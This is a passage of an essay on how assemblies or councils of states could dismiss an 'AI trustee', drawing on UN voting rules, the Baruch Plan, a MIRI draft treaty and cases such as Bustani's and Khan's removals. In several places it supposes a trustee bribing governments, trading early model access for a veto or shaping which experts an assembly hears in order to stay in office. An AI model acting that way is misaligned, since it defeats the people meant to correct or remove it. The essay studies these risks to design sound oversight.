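Both assemblies give each state one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as many votes as China. The General Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of the members that vote, which is 129 states if all 193 vote.

By the UN's estimates for mid-2025, the 64 most populous members have about 7.47 billion of the world's 8.23 billion people. The other 129 therefore have at most

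(8.23 − 7.47) ÷ 8.23 ≈ 9%

of the world's population. Their governments could dismiss an AI trustee even if the governments of the other 91% wanted to keep it. It would take even fewer people to save a bad trustee. If all members vote, 65 votes against are enough to defeat a motion, and the 65 least populous members have about 77 million people between them, or roughly 1% of humanity.

Small states rarely vote as a single bloc. The 114 governments that voted against South Africa included India, the Soviet Union and the United States, so the decision also had broad support among large countries. But a rule for removing an AI trustee has to work even when someone is trying hard to exploit it, and 65 small governments would be an obvious target.

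The usual argument for one vote per state is that it protects weak countries from strong ones. This argument has some force for AI, because the most capable developers are in the United States and China, and a small country without an AI industry has less reason to protect those developers.

### Weighting the votes

An assembly could give each government votes in proportion to its population, but this would move the risk from small governments to large ones. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, according to *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026), a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber, so together they could block any decision that required two-thirds of the votes.

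| | Smallest number of states that could dismiss a trustee | Smallest group that could save one |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two-thirds needed | 129 states, with as little as 9% of the world's people | 65 states, with as little as 1% |
| Votes by population, two-thirds needed | About 18 states | India and China |

Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, suggested a compromise in 1946. He wanted each country's votes to be proportional to the square root of its population. Suppose that n people vote on a question, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The chance that one person's vote decides the result is about

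√(2 ÷ πn),

so it shrinks as the country grows, but more slowly than the population rises. A citizen's influence on the world assembly is roughly this chance multiplied by the number of votes the country has. If that number is proportional to √n, the two effects cancel out and every citizen in the world has the same influence. India has about 3,700 times as many people as Iceland, so it would have about 60 times as many votes.

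The formula assumes that citizens decide how their government votes. In a dictatorship they don't, so giving the government more votes gives the dictator more power.

The European Union uses a simpler method for many of its laws. A proposal needs the support of 55% of member states, which must together have 65% of the EU's population. A world assembly with both tests could not dismiss a trustee on the votes of small states alone or large states alone. But the trustee would stay in office if the vote failed either test, so removal would be less likely.

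### An elected world parliament

A parliament could represent people without going through their governments. The European Parliament shows this can work across borders. Voters in 27 countries elect its 720 members, who can remove the entire European Commission, the EU's executive, with two-thirds of the votes cast if those votes also come from a majority of all members.

A world parliament with 1,000 seats would have one seat for every 8.2 million people. India would have about 178 seats, China 172 and the United States 42. Nearly half of the UN's members have too few people for a full seat, so they would need a guaranteed minimum or shared constituencies.

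A campaign for a UN parliamentary assembly proposes to start with members of national parliaments and to hold direct elections later. The European Parliament developed this way. Its predecessor first met in 1952, and voters first elected members directly in 1979.

The larger difficulty is that much of the world does not hold free elections. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, estimated in 2025 that 72% of people live in autocracies. China's 172 members would probably vote as their government told them to. Excluding autocracies would avoid this, but it would leave out most of the people the parliament was supposed to represent.

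### An assembly chosen by lot

A lottery can choose members without an election. In 2021, a group of civil society organisations with no official mandate tried this for the first time on a global scale. Their Global Assembly discussed how humanity should respond to climate change. They chose its members in three steps:

1. A computer picked 100 points on the world map, giving more populous areas a better chance. China and India received 18 points each.
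2. A local organisation near each point recruited four to six candidates who lived within 200 kilometres.
3. A second lottery took one candidate from each point, so that the group roughly matched the world's population in age, gender, education and attitude to climate change.

According to the organisers' own report, Global Assembly (2022), 99 members took part and 98 stayed to the end. They met online for 68 hours, mostly in small groups with a facilitator, and approved a joint declaration by majority vote that December. The share who described themselves as very interested in the climate crisis rose from 53% to 69%.

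Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, give a more critical account, even though the lead author had chaired one of the project's advisory committees. They found that some local organisations had recruited friends or acquaintances. The rules forbade this, but approaching strangers was hard during a pandemic, and sometimes dangerous in places with high crime or an authoritarian government.

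They also found a narrower range of views than in the wider public debate about climate change. About a third of the members had said when they were chosen that they did not think climate change was a global crisis. Yet neither denial of climate change nor deep criticism of capitalism featured in the discussions. One likely reason is that experts set the terms of the debate. The experts gave their evidence in recorded talks, so members had little chance to question them, and many members treated the facilitators as teachers.

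This would be a serious flaw in a body deciding whether to dismiss an AI trustee. If the trustee could influence the choice of experts, it would have little need to bribe the members. The assembly would have to hear live witnesses from both sides, as a jury does, and question them.

A hundred people is also a small sample. Suppose that 55% of humanity would keep the trustee and 45% would dismiss it. If a fair lottery chose 99 people and discussion changed no one's mind, the number voting for dismissal would have a mean of 99 × 0.45 ≈ 44.6 and a standard deviation of √(99 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 4.95, so the chance of at least 50 votes for dismissal, a majority, would be about 16%. With 999 people, it would be less than 0.1%. An assembly with the power of removal should therefore have closer to a thousand members than a hundred, or require more than a bare majority.

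As with a panel of protectors, a lottery makes it hard to bribe members in advance but does not protect them after the draw. Some may be poor or live in a war zone, so keeping sessions short and members' names secret would help. Such an assembly seems best suited to deciding a case that someone else has investigated and brought, because its members would lack the time and expertise to monitor a developer themselves.

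The Global Assembly did not test whether anyone would obey such a body. Curato and colleagues concluded that it had a modest effect on that year's UN climate conference, partly because the organisers had no agreement with governments about what would happen to its recommendations.

### Bribery, dictatorship and delay

Votes in the General Assembly can already be bought to some extent. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (2008), by Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele, compared American aid with the voting records of 143 countries between 1973 and 2002. It found strong evidence that aid bought votes, particularly when it was a grant or a contribution to a government's general budget. A rich AI trustee could afford to buy votes too. If a small government's vote cost $100 million, the 65 votes needed to block a dismissal would cost $6.5 billion, a small fraction of the value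 of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

A secret ballot makes bribery riskier because the buyer cannot check how a government voted. The Seabed Authority voted in secret in 2024, and Lodge lost heavily despite the alleged payments. But secrecy also prevents citizens from finding out how their government voted, and it isn't clear that any voting rule can protect against bribery without doing the same. At the same meeting, Canada, Samoa and Singapore objected to holding an informal secret vote first, because they wanted more transparency.

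Some people would object to giving dictators any say over who controls AI. One reply is that undemocratic governments can still vote the right way, as the Soviet Union did, whatever its motives, when it voted to end South Africa's mandate. Another is that people in China and Saudi Arabia are beneficiaries too, and leaving out their governments would leave them with no voice. Although neither reply shows that these governments speak for their people, they support the claim that a vote including them is better than one without them, provided that no small group of governments can decide the result alone.

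Assemblies can vote quickly, despite their reputation for being slow. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and six days later the General Assembly voted 141 to 5 in an emergency session to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia ignored the demand, as South Africa had ignored an earlier one. A world assembly of any design could probably decide within weeks to remove an AI trustee, but it would depend on powerful states to enforce the decision.

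## What happens if a council of powerful states holds the power?

If a dismissed AI trustee refused to leave, someone would have to send police into its data centres, cut off its supply of chips, or impose sanctions on the country that protected it. Only a few governments could do this, and they would want to decide for themselves when to act. They would also have the most to lose from a bad decision, because the leading laboratories are on their territory and their armies and companies use the models. The United States and China are therefore unlikely to let 129 smaller states choose who controls the technology.

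Powerful states would probably prefer something like the UN Security Council. It has fifteen members, but five of them (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) are permanent, and any of the five can veto a decision that isn't procedural.

### One patron is enough

Suppose Ruth's will had let five relatives dismiss Daniel, but only if all five agreed. Daniel could then ignore most of the family as long as one uncle supported him. An AI trustee could do the same with a council of five states that each had a veto, and it would have much more to offer than Daniel. It could give one government early access to new models in return for vetoing any attempt to remove it.

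Unanimity is hard to reach even if the trustee bribes nobody. Suppose each of five members would support a justified removal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All five would support it with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one time in three. The table compares this with lower thresholds, and assumes that each member would also support an unjustified removal with probability 0.2.

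| Votes needed to remove | Chance of removing a bad trustee | Chance of removing a good trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
| Five of five | 33% | 0.03% |

A veto for every member makes wrongful removal extremely rare, but two-thirds of the trustees who should go would stay.

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) describes this problem more generally in terms of "veto players", the people or groups that must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis argues that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move further apart, and as each one becomes more united internally. To illustrate the last condition, a government is probably more likely to change its mind about the trustee when its ministers disagree than when they all think alike.

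The distance between members' positions can matter even more than their number. Suppose a council has five members, each with a veto, and each supports 80% of justified removals. If they vote independently, about 33% of justified removals succeed. If they always vote the same way, 80% succeed. If exactly one member objects each time, and the five take turns, none succeeds.

For AI, something close to the second pattern seems more likely. If a trustee favours China, the United States will want to dismiss it and China will want to keep it. The members might agree more easily about a trustee that was merely incompetent, or whose models threatened all of them.

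### The Baruch Plan

American officials tried to get around the veto in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June.

Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that might threaten world security. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and promote peaceful uses. Only the Authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more about them than anyone else to detect misuse. Once the Authority was working properly, the United States would stop making bombs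 and dispose of those it had.

The Authority would have been a close precedent for an AI trustee, since it would have held the most dangerous technology of its time for everyone's benefit. It would have spread its plants around the world, so a government might have seized one. Baruch estimated that the country could then build a bomb within a year.

He therefore wanted penalties that were as immediate and certain as possible for seizing a plant, interfering with the Authority or possessing a bomb. Automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). It also conflicted with the UN Charter, which let each of the five permanent members block a penalty, including one against itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said. He added that the time between a violation and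 a response would be too short for long debates. He wanted to limit the veto only for atomic energy.

In his speech, Baruch focused on governments that broke the rules. He said much less about an Authority that failed in its own duties, and he included no procedure for dismissing the people who ran it.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a counterproposal. He rejected any attempt to weaken the veto, and later said that his government could not accept Baruch's proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information. The Soviet Union feared that the United States would control the majority if decisions were made by majority vote. At a meeting on 5 March 1947, recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council official records, 2nd year* (1947), Gromyko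 argued that his country could not rely on the goodwill of the states that would control the Authority.

This fear was reasonable. A US State Department document from 1946 advised Baruch's team to canvass the Commission's members for the "best possible majority", and to use the vote to show whether the Soviet government was intransigent. According to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Commission approved a report on 30 December that recommended a treaty with no veto for wilful violators. Ten members voted in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

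Ten members voted for the report, but it then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan failed. Some delegates had expected this. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that they praised Baruch's speech in public but called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private.

Baruch might have failed even without that clause. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The same collection of Soviet documents shows that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but he wanted it within the Security Council system, where he would have kept his veto.

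Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about AI and conclude that the failure of international control was "overdetermined". The two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world, and expected very different things from an agreement. By the middle of 1946, American officials had given up what hope they had for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing much from a single case, and list several ways AI differs. One difference makes the veto problem look worse for AI. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful, so a government would give up more by letting others overrule it.

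The world later got a weaker arrangement. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the Commission closed in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with only partial controls.

### A draft agreement that keeps the veto

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) try to design an agreement that works with the veto in place. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their draft treaty would ban the largest training runs, restrict some AI research, and put large groups of AI chips under inspection.

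A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do most of the daily work. It would restrict AI development rather than run its own model, so the Director-General would not be an AI trustee in the full sense. But the office would be powerful, because the Technical Body could pause a training run it found worrying, and nobody could move AI chips without its approval.

An Executive Council would supervise the Technical Body. Its first members would be the United States and China, though others might join later. Article III of the draft gives the rules:

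1. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them.
2. All "proactive" decisions of the Council require consensus among its members. If they cannot reach consensus, they do not adopt the proposed change.
3. Each member can veto decisions of the Technical Body.

The draft has no separate voting rule for a recall, so the consensus rule presumably applies. The word "proactive" leaves a little doubt, since a recall could be seen as a reaction to misconduct. But then Article III would have no voting rule for recalls.

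Suppose China favours a Director-General who has ignored signs of secret training runs in Chinese data centres. The United States proposes a recall, China refuses, and the Director-General stays. The United States could still overrule the Director-General by vetoing the Technical Body's decisions one at a time, but this would not help much, because a veto cannot force anyone to investigate.

The United States could refuse to reappoint the Director-General at the end of the term, since reappointment would also need consensus. If the misconduct began at a random point in a four-year term, the Director-General would remain for another two years on average. A refusal might leave the office empty, because Article III does not provide for an acting Director-General if the two governments cannot agree on a successor.

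Scher and colleagues partly allow for this kind of deadlock. The United States and China would each keep their own inspectors and intelligence agencies, so neither would depend on the Director-General to catch the other cheating. This precaution is sensible for an agreement between two rivals, but it does less for everyone else, because most countries have no means of checking either of them.

A larger Council would find it even harder to dismiss anyone. If each member independently supports a justified recall with probability 0.8, a Council of two supports it unanimously 64% of the time, a Council of three 51% and a Council of five 33%. Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping the Council small, which is that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change.

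### Letting the mandate run out

Vetoes work differently in other parts of the draft, where a refusal stops something from happening or continuing. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Medium-sized training runs could start only with written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

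In the same way, an AI trustee could have a two-year mandate that ended unless every council member voted to renew it. A patron could no longer keep the trustee in office by vetoing its dismissal, because any other member could refuse to renew the mandate. In Tsebelis's terms, the trustee's departure would be the status quo, and any veto would preserve it. The United States used its veto this way in 1996 to deny UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term.

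Requiring all five members to vote for renewal nearly eliminates the failure to remove a bad trustee. If each member independently has a 20% chance of voting wrongly, a bad trustee would be renewed about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But a good trustee would also need all five votes, and would get them only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This swaps the earlier probabilities of keeping a bad trustee and removing a good one.

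More reliable members would help a good trustee less than one might expect. If each would vote to renew it with probability 0.95, it would survive a single vote 77% of the time. It would survive five in a row with probability

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28,

so even a trustee that almost everyone trusted would probably lose office within ten years.

### What a member can demand for its vote

A member may also refuse to renew for reasons that have nothing to do with the trustee's conduct. The Security Council already has to renew the mandates of many UN operations. In February 1999, China vetoed an extension for about a thousand peacekeepers in Macedonia. China said the region no longer needed them, but Macedonia had established diplomatic relations with Taiwan a month earlier, and most observers saw the veto as punishment for that.

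Russia obtained concessions on Syria, its ally, over several years. In 2014, the Council allowed UN aid convoys to enter Syria through four border crossings without the government's consent, but it had to renew this permission regularly. Russian pressure and vetoes reduced the crossings to two in January 2020 and one that July. In July 2023, Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal.

A member can shut down a body that is investigating it. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions against North Korea. The panel had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons.

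These cases are exceptions. Most renewals cause little trouble, and the Council has repeatedly renewed the UN force in Cyprus since 1964. But control of advanced AI would be worth far more than an aid route or a thousand peacekeepers, so members would have a much stronger reason to bargain.

The member that needs the trustee least can demand the most. Suppose that a lapse in the mandate would cost four members $50 billion each, but would cost the fifth only $5 billion because it has strong AI companies of its own. Renewal is therefore worth $200 billion to the four and $5 billion to the fifth. In a standard bargaining model, named after the mathematician John Nash, the four act together and the two sides share the total gain equally. The fifth member then receives a payment T such that

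5 + T = 200 − T,

which gives T = $97.5 billion. The real figure would depend on how well each side bargained and on whether the others made threats too. The trustee might pay the price itself, by giving the fifth member early access to models or rules that favoured its companies. That would breach the trustee's duty to treat its beneficiaries impartially, but the alternative might be losing office.

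The size of the ransom depends heavily on who takes control after a lapse. If it is the country where the computers are, that country benefits from a lapse and has a good reason to cause one. If a caretaker chosen in advance takes over, a veto achieves less. A lapse should therefore end only the trustee's mandate, not the trust itself, and the agreement should name the caretaker before anyone knows who will want to block a renewal. A good caretaker would also protect the public from a sudden gap in control. But a member that preferred the caretaker to the trustee could still use its veto to make the switch.

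Another way to reduce ransom is to end the mandate only if at least two members refuse to renew it. With the earlier probabilities, a good trustee would then survive 74% of votes and a bad one only 0.7%. No member could hold the trustee to ransom alone, though two could together. But no great power would have a veto, and great powers rarely join such a council without one.

### The states outside the council

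A council can also fail when its members agree. The veto only protects members from each other. If a trustee served the United States and China well at the expense of Kenya, a council of those two countries would leave it in place, because neither would have a reason to object.

Most of humanity would have no government on the council. The United States and China have about 21% of the world's people, and all five permanent members of the Security Council together have about 25%. Under the draft agreement, the Council could invite other parties of its choice to take part in its debates, but they would have no vote. States that refused to join could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. Their people would live with decisions their governments had no part in, about a technology that could kill them as easily as it could kill Americans. This is a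 serious objection by the usual standard of legitimacy.

Supporters of such a council reply that a body without the powerful states could not enforce anything. Scher and colleagues argue that any workable agreement must reflect who holds power over AI, and that countries with large armies and economies will join only if it serves their interests. They think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in the other potential developers, or stop them from becoming a threat. The General Assembly's experience with South Africa supports at least part of this reply, since 114 votes did not make South Africa withdraw any troops from Namibia.

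The reply shows that the powerful states must take part, but not that they alone should decide or that each needs a veto over every removal. They could, for example, give up the veto when they have an obvious interest in the case. Article 27 of the UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on settling it peacefully, although members have seldom applied this rule. A similar rule could make the state that hosts an AI trustee abstain from voting on the trustee's dismissal. If that state would otherwise always protect the trustee, the rule would raise the chance of a justified removal from zero to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

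A trustee could still look for a patron elsewhere, and a secret patron would be hard to exclude. The host would also have to accept the rule before it knew whether it would like the trustee. That may be easiest while several countries still think they could become the host. Once one of them has the trustee on its territory, it will have much the same reason to keep its veto as the Soviet Union had in 1946.

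## How have heads of international organisations been removed?

States already supervise people who hold office on the world's behalf, such as the Secretary-General of the United Nations and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. They have forced several such officials out, sometimes for misconduct and sometimes because a powerful government wanted someone else. These cases are the closest precedents for how an assembly or council of states would treat an AI trustee it wanted to dismiss.

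### What the treaties provide

Founding treaties usually set out how to appoint the head of an organisation but not how to dismiss them. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. The article has no procedure for dismissal and does not fix the length of the term.

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons, also does not mention dismissing the head of the body it created. That body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspects its members' facilities. The members meet in a Conference, which appoints a Director-General for four years on the recommendation of a smaller Executive Council and can renew the appointment once.

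The World Bank's founding agreement lets the executive directors, who represent the member governments, remove the president at any time without needing a particular reason.

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), has more safeguards. Article 46 allows a judge or prosecutor to be removed only for serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or inability to do the job. The Assembly of States Parties, where each member state has one vote, decides by secret ballot. Removing a judge requires a recommendation from two-thirds of the other judges and the votes of two-thirds of all member states. Removing the prosecutor requires the votes of more than half of the member states, with no prior recommendation. The accused official must have a full opportunity to present evidence and make submissions.

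When a treaty does not say whether an official can be removed, lawyers can argue either that whoever appoints him can also dismiss him or that a fixed term means he stays until it ends. In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice held that silence did not protect South Africa, but South Africa was a state that had repudiated its duties. The best-known test for an individual came in 2002.

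### The campaign against José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the Conference renewed it by acclamation until May 2005. The OPCW later claimed that some members already disliked his management and had agreed only because there was no other candidate. Bustani replied that a year would have been long enough to find one, since the organisation found his replacement in two months.

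The United States, which paid about 22% of the OPCW's budget, led the campaign to remove him. On 28 February 2002, its representative criticised his management and asked him to resign, according to *Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The American charges included poor financial management, a lack of transparency and the destruction of staff morale.

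Bustani believed he was really removed for trying to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the American government was building a case for war over Iraq's alleged weapons. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, maintained that the reason was Bustani's incompetence. Both explanations could be partly true, and no court has decided between them.

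The United States first asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence. On 21 March, 17 members voted for it, 5 voted against and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so it failed. The United States then called for a special session of the full Conference. On 22 April, 53 days after the request to resign, the Conference voted to dismiss Bustani immediately, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

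The treatment of abstentions decided both votes. In the Council, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against the motion. The Conference counted only votes for and against, so the motion had the support of

48 ÷ (48 + 7) ≈ 87%

of the votes that mattered, well above the two-thirds it needed. If the Conference had required two-thirds of the 98 states that took part, the motion would have needed 66 votes and Bustani would have kept his job. If the Council had ignored abstentions, he would have lost there, by 17 votes to 5.

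Many governments apparently wanted neither to endorse the dismissal nor to offend the United States. A rule for removing an AI trustee should therefore settle in advance how to count abstentions. Counting them against removal would let the trustee stay by persuading enough members to abstain, while ignoring them would let a minority of members dismiss it if the rest abstain.

The result is also weak evidence that the charges were true. Bustani alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions, a fifth of the budget, if he stayed. A government that thought him an excellent director might still have voted against him if it believed losing that money would harm the organisation more than losing him.

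### What the tribunal could give back

Bustani took the OPCW to the tribunal that July. The organisation replied that he was not a member of staff, and that its highest political body had made a political decision that no employment court could review. The tribunal disagreed and held that ending one official's appointment is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political.

It then ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned roughly as follows:

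1. International organisations cannot work properly unless their officials are independent of governments. A fixed term helps to protect the head's independence.
2. If the body that appoints the head could end the term whenever it liked, the head would be vulnerable to pressure and to changes in politics.
3. Dismissal might still be justified, exceptionally, for grave misconduct.
4. But such a dismissal is a punishment, so the official must first be able to defend himself effectively before an independent and impartial body.
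5. The Conference gave extremely vague reasons, referring only to a "lack of confidence" in Bustani, and gave him no such procedure.

The tribunal found that the Conference had convened its session correctly. It did not decide whether the American charges were accurate, so the ruling does not show that Bustani was a good manager. It also did not rule on his claim that the Conference had misused its authority under American pressure.

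The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less any termination pay he had already received. It also awarded him €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he planned to give to the OPCW's work in developing countries. The OPCW had to pay, so all its members bore the cost, including those that had voted to keep him. If the United States paid its usual 22%, its share of the moral damages was about €11,000.

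Bustani did not ask for his job back. By the time the tribunal ruled in July 2003, his successor had been running the OPCW for about a year and the United States had invaded Iraq. If Bustani was right about the American motive, the United States had by then already got what it wanted from his removal.

There is a reasonable case against the tribunal's approach. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that the head of an international organisation is not only an employee. Much of the job is diplomacy, and a head whom the main governments refuse to deal with may be unable to do it, even if he has done nothing wrong. National leaders often dismiss ministers for this reason. But if a loss of confidence is enough, the largest contributor can dismiss any head by announcing that it has lost confidence and threatening to stop paying. The tribunal's rule makes that harder, but it also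 keeps some honest, ineffective heads in office.

### Refusing to renew a term

A government can avoid having to prove a case against the head of an international organisation by waiting for the head's term to end. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat, began a five-year term as UN Secretary-General in January 1992. In June 1996, the American government announced that it would oppose a second term, saying he had been too slow to reform the UN. He had also quarrelled with the Americans over the war in Bosnia, and Republicans were attacking him during that year's presidential election.

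On 19 November, 14 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to reappoint Boutros-Ghali, but the United States used its veto. Kofi Annan, a Ghanaian whom the Americans preferred, replaced him in January. Nobody had to accuse Boutros-Ghali of misconduct, hold a hearing or pay compensation, because he had no right to a second term.

The United States got rid of Boutros-Ghali lawfully with a single vote, whereas removing Bustani took 48 votes and was unlawful. The main legal difference was that Bustani had three years left in his term. A renewable term therefore weakens the head's independence, as it would a protector's. The members of the International Seabed Authority also waited until the end of a term to replace their leader in 2024, but no single state could decide that result.

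### Refusing to work with the incumbent

Trygve Lie, the Norwegian who became the UN's first Secretary-General in 1946, had more support but still could not stay in office. The Soviet Union was infuriated by his backing for the UN's military defence of South Korea and vetoed his reappointment in October 1950. The United States threatened to veto anyone else.

With the Security Council deadlocked, the General Assembly voted 46 to 5 to extend Lie's term by three years. The Soviet Union argued that the Assembly could not do this without a recommendation from the Council. From February 1951, when his original term ended, Soviet officials treated the office as vacant and addressed their letters to the Secretariat instead of to Lie.

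Lie announced his resignation in November 1952 and left the following April, when Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden replaced him. The Soviet boycott had made it difficult for him to mediate between the two sides of the Cold War, which was a large part of his job. American politicians were also accusing the UN of employing Communists, and morale among its staff was poor.

The Assembly's vote kept Lie in office but could not make the Soviet Union cooperate with him. Governments could likewise refuse to cooperate with an AI trustee, which would hinder it wherever it needed their help, for example to inspect data centres on their territory. A trustee that could do its work without their help would be less vulnerable.

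### Paul Wolfowitz's resignation

Paul Wolfowitz, a former deputy head of the US Defense Department, became president of the World Bank in 2005. His partner, Shaha Riza, already worked there. To avoid a conflict of interest, he arranged for her to move to the State Department while the Bank kept paying her, and her salary rose from about $133,000 to more than $193,000.

Details of the pay rise that World Bank president Paul Wolfowitz had arranged for his partner, a Bank employee, became public in April 2007. The Bank's staff association called for his resignation and several European governments wanted him to go, while the White House defended him. In May, a group of seven executive directors concluded that he had broken the Bank's rules. Three days later, he agreed to resign at the end of June. In a statement, the board accepted his assurance that he had acted ethically and in good faith.

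The directors never had to vote on removing Wolfowitz, but everyone knew that they could. The United States had only about 16% of the votes and could not veto the decision. By custom, it still chose the next president, and it nominated another American, Robert Zoellick. Because the Europeans could push Wolfowitz out but could not install their own candidate, it was harder to dismiss their complaints as an attempt to take over the Bank.

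A negotiated resignation is quick because it leaves the disagreement unresolved. The public learned both that Wolfowitz had broken the rules and that the World Bank accepted he had acted in good faith. A fast exit may be worth that ambiguity, but the next president will be less sure what is forbidden.

### Takeshi Kasai and the World Health Organization

Cases that went through formal misconduct proceedings should be clearer. Takeshi Kasai, a Japanese doctor, was the World Health Organization's director for the Western Pacific. In October 2021, members of his staff complained internally that he was racist and abusive, and the Associated Press reported the complaint in January 2022. Kasai admitted that he had been hard on his staff but denied targeting any nationality.

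The organisation put him on leave in August 2022, investigated, and dismissed him in March 2023 after finding misconduct. It had never dismissed a regional director before. Under its constitution, the Executive Board appoints regional directors in agreement with the governments of the region, but the constitution does not mention dismissal. Even after the misconduct finding, the region's governments were reportedly split, with 13 for dismissal, 11 against and one abstention.

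### Karim Khan and the International Criminal Court

The ICC's treaty provided for dismissal, unlike the World Health Organization's. But member states still had to improvise much of the procedure when they used that provision against Karim Khan, a British barrister who began a nine-year term as the court's prosecutor in 2021.

In the summer of 2024, the court's Independent Oversight Mechanism received allegations that Khan had sexually harassed a woman on his staff. He denies them. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court who is highly critical of the process, writes that the Mechanism closed the matter because the woman had not made a formal complaint, although its mandate did not clearly require one. She feared that the court's enemies would exploit a complaint, according to Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC*.

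The member states then asked the UN's internal investigators to take over, although the member states' own rules allowed only the Mechanism to investigate elected officials. They changed the rules in December 2025, the same month the UN investigators submitted their report.

Three independent judges reviewed the findings and gave a confidential opinion in March 2026. According to unverified leaks, they thought the evidence did not prove misconduct beyond reasonable doubt. In April, the Assembly's executive committee, the Bureau, voted 15 to 4, with two abstentions, to go ahead anyway.

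Laucci argues that the Bureau had no power to do this. He reads the new rules as letting it depart from the judges' opinion only if the judges had found some kind of misconduct, though he concedes that two of the rules appear to conflict. He also thinks the choice of investigators caused part of the trouble. UN disciplinary cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, but the tribunal that decided Bustani's case, which also covers the ICC, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The same evidence could easily meet the UN standard and fail the tribunal's. So even if the leaks are accurate, the judges did not necessarily think Khan was innocent.

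The Bureau suspended Khan in June 2026. On 24 July, 82 of the 125 member states voted to dismiss him for serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty. Diplomats told the news agency AFP that 13 states voted against and 15 abstained, according to ARY News' *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026). Dismissing a prosecutor takes 63 votes, but the same vote would not have removed a judge, which takes 84.

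Khan's lawyer complained that the Assembly excluded him from the session and did not let him make submissions, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). American sanctions prevented Khan from travelling to New York, where the session was held.

Those sanctions are one reason some people suspect that politics influenced the result. The United States imposed them after Khan obtained arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. Days before the vote, the United States also announced a campaign to "dismantle" the court, according to WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026).

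But the evidence of American control is much weaker than in Bustani's case. The United States does not belong to the ICC, so it could not call the session or vote, and the complaint came from a colleague who believed in the court's work. Someone who wanted to protect Netanyahu would also have gained fairly little from the dismissal, because it left the warrants in place and only the court's judges can withdraw them. FIDH's *International Criminal Court Prosecutor’s removal* (2026), a statement from a federation of human rights groups, welcomed the decision as proof that no elected official is above accountability, but condemned the political attacks on the court.

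Khan's team was still talking about a legal challenge after the vote, though a Prospect writer thought it unlikely to succeed. An appeal would not suspend his removal. His case would differ from Bustani's because the Rome Statute expressly allows dismissal and independent judges reviewed the evidence. A tribunal might have to decide whether the judges' review was enough if the Assembly could disregard their findings.

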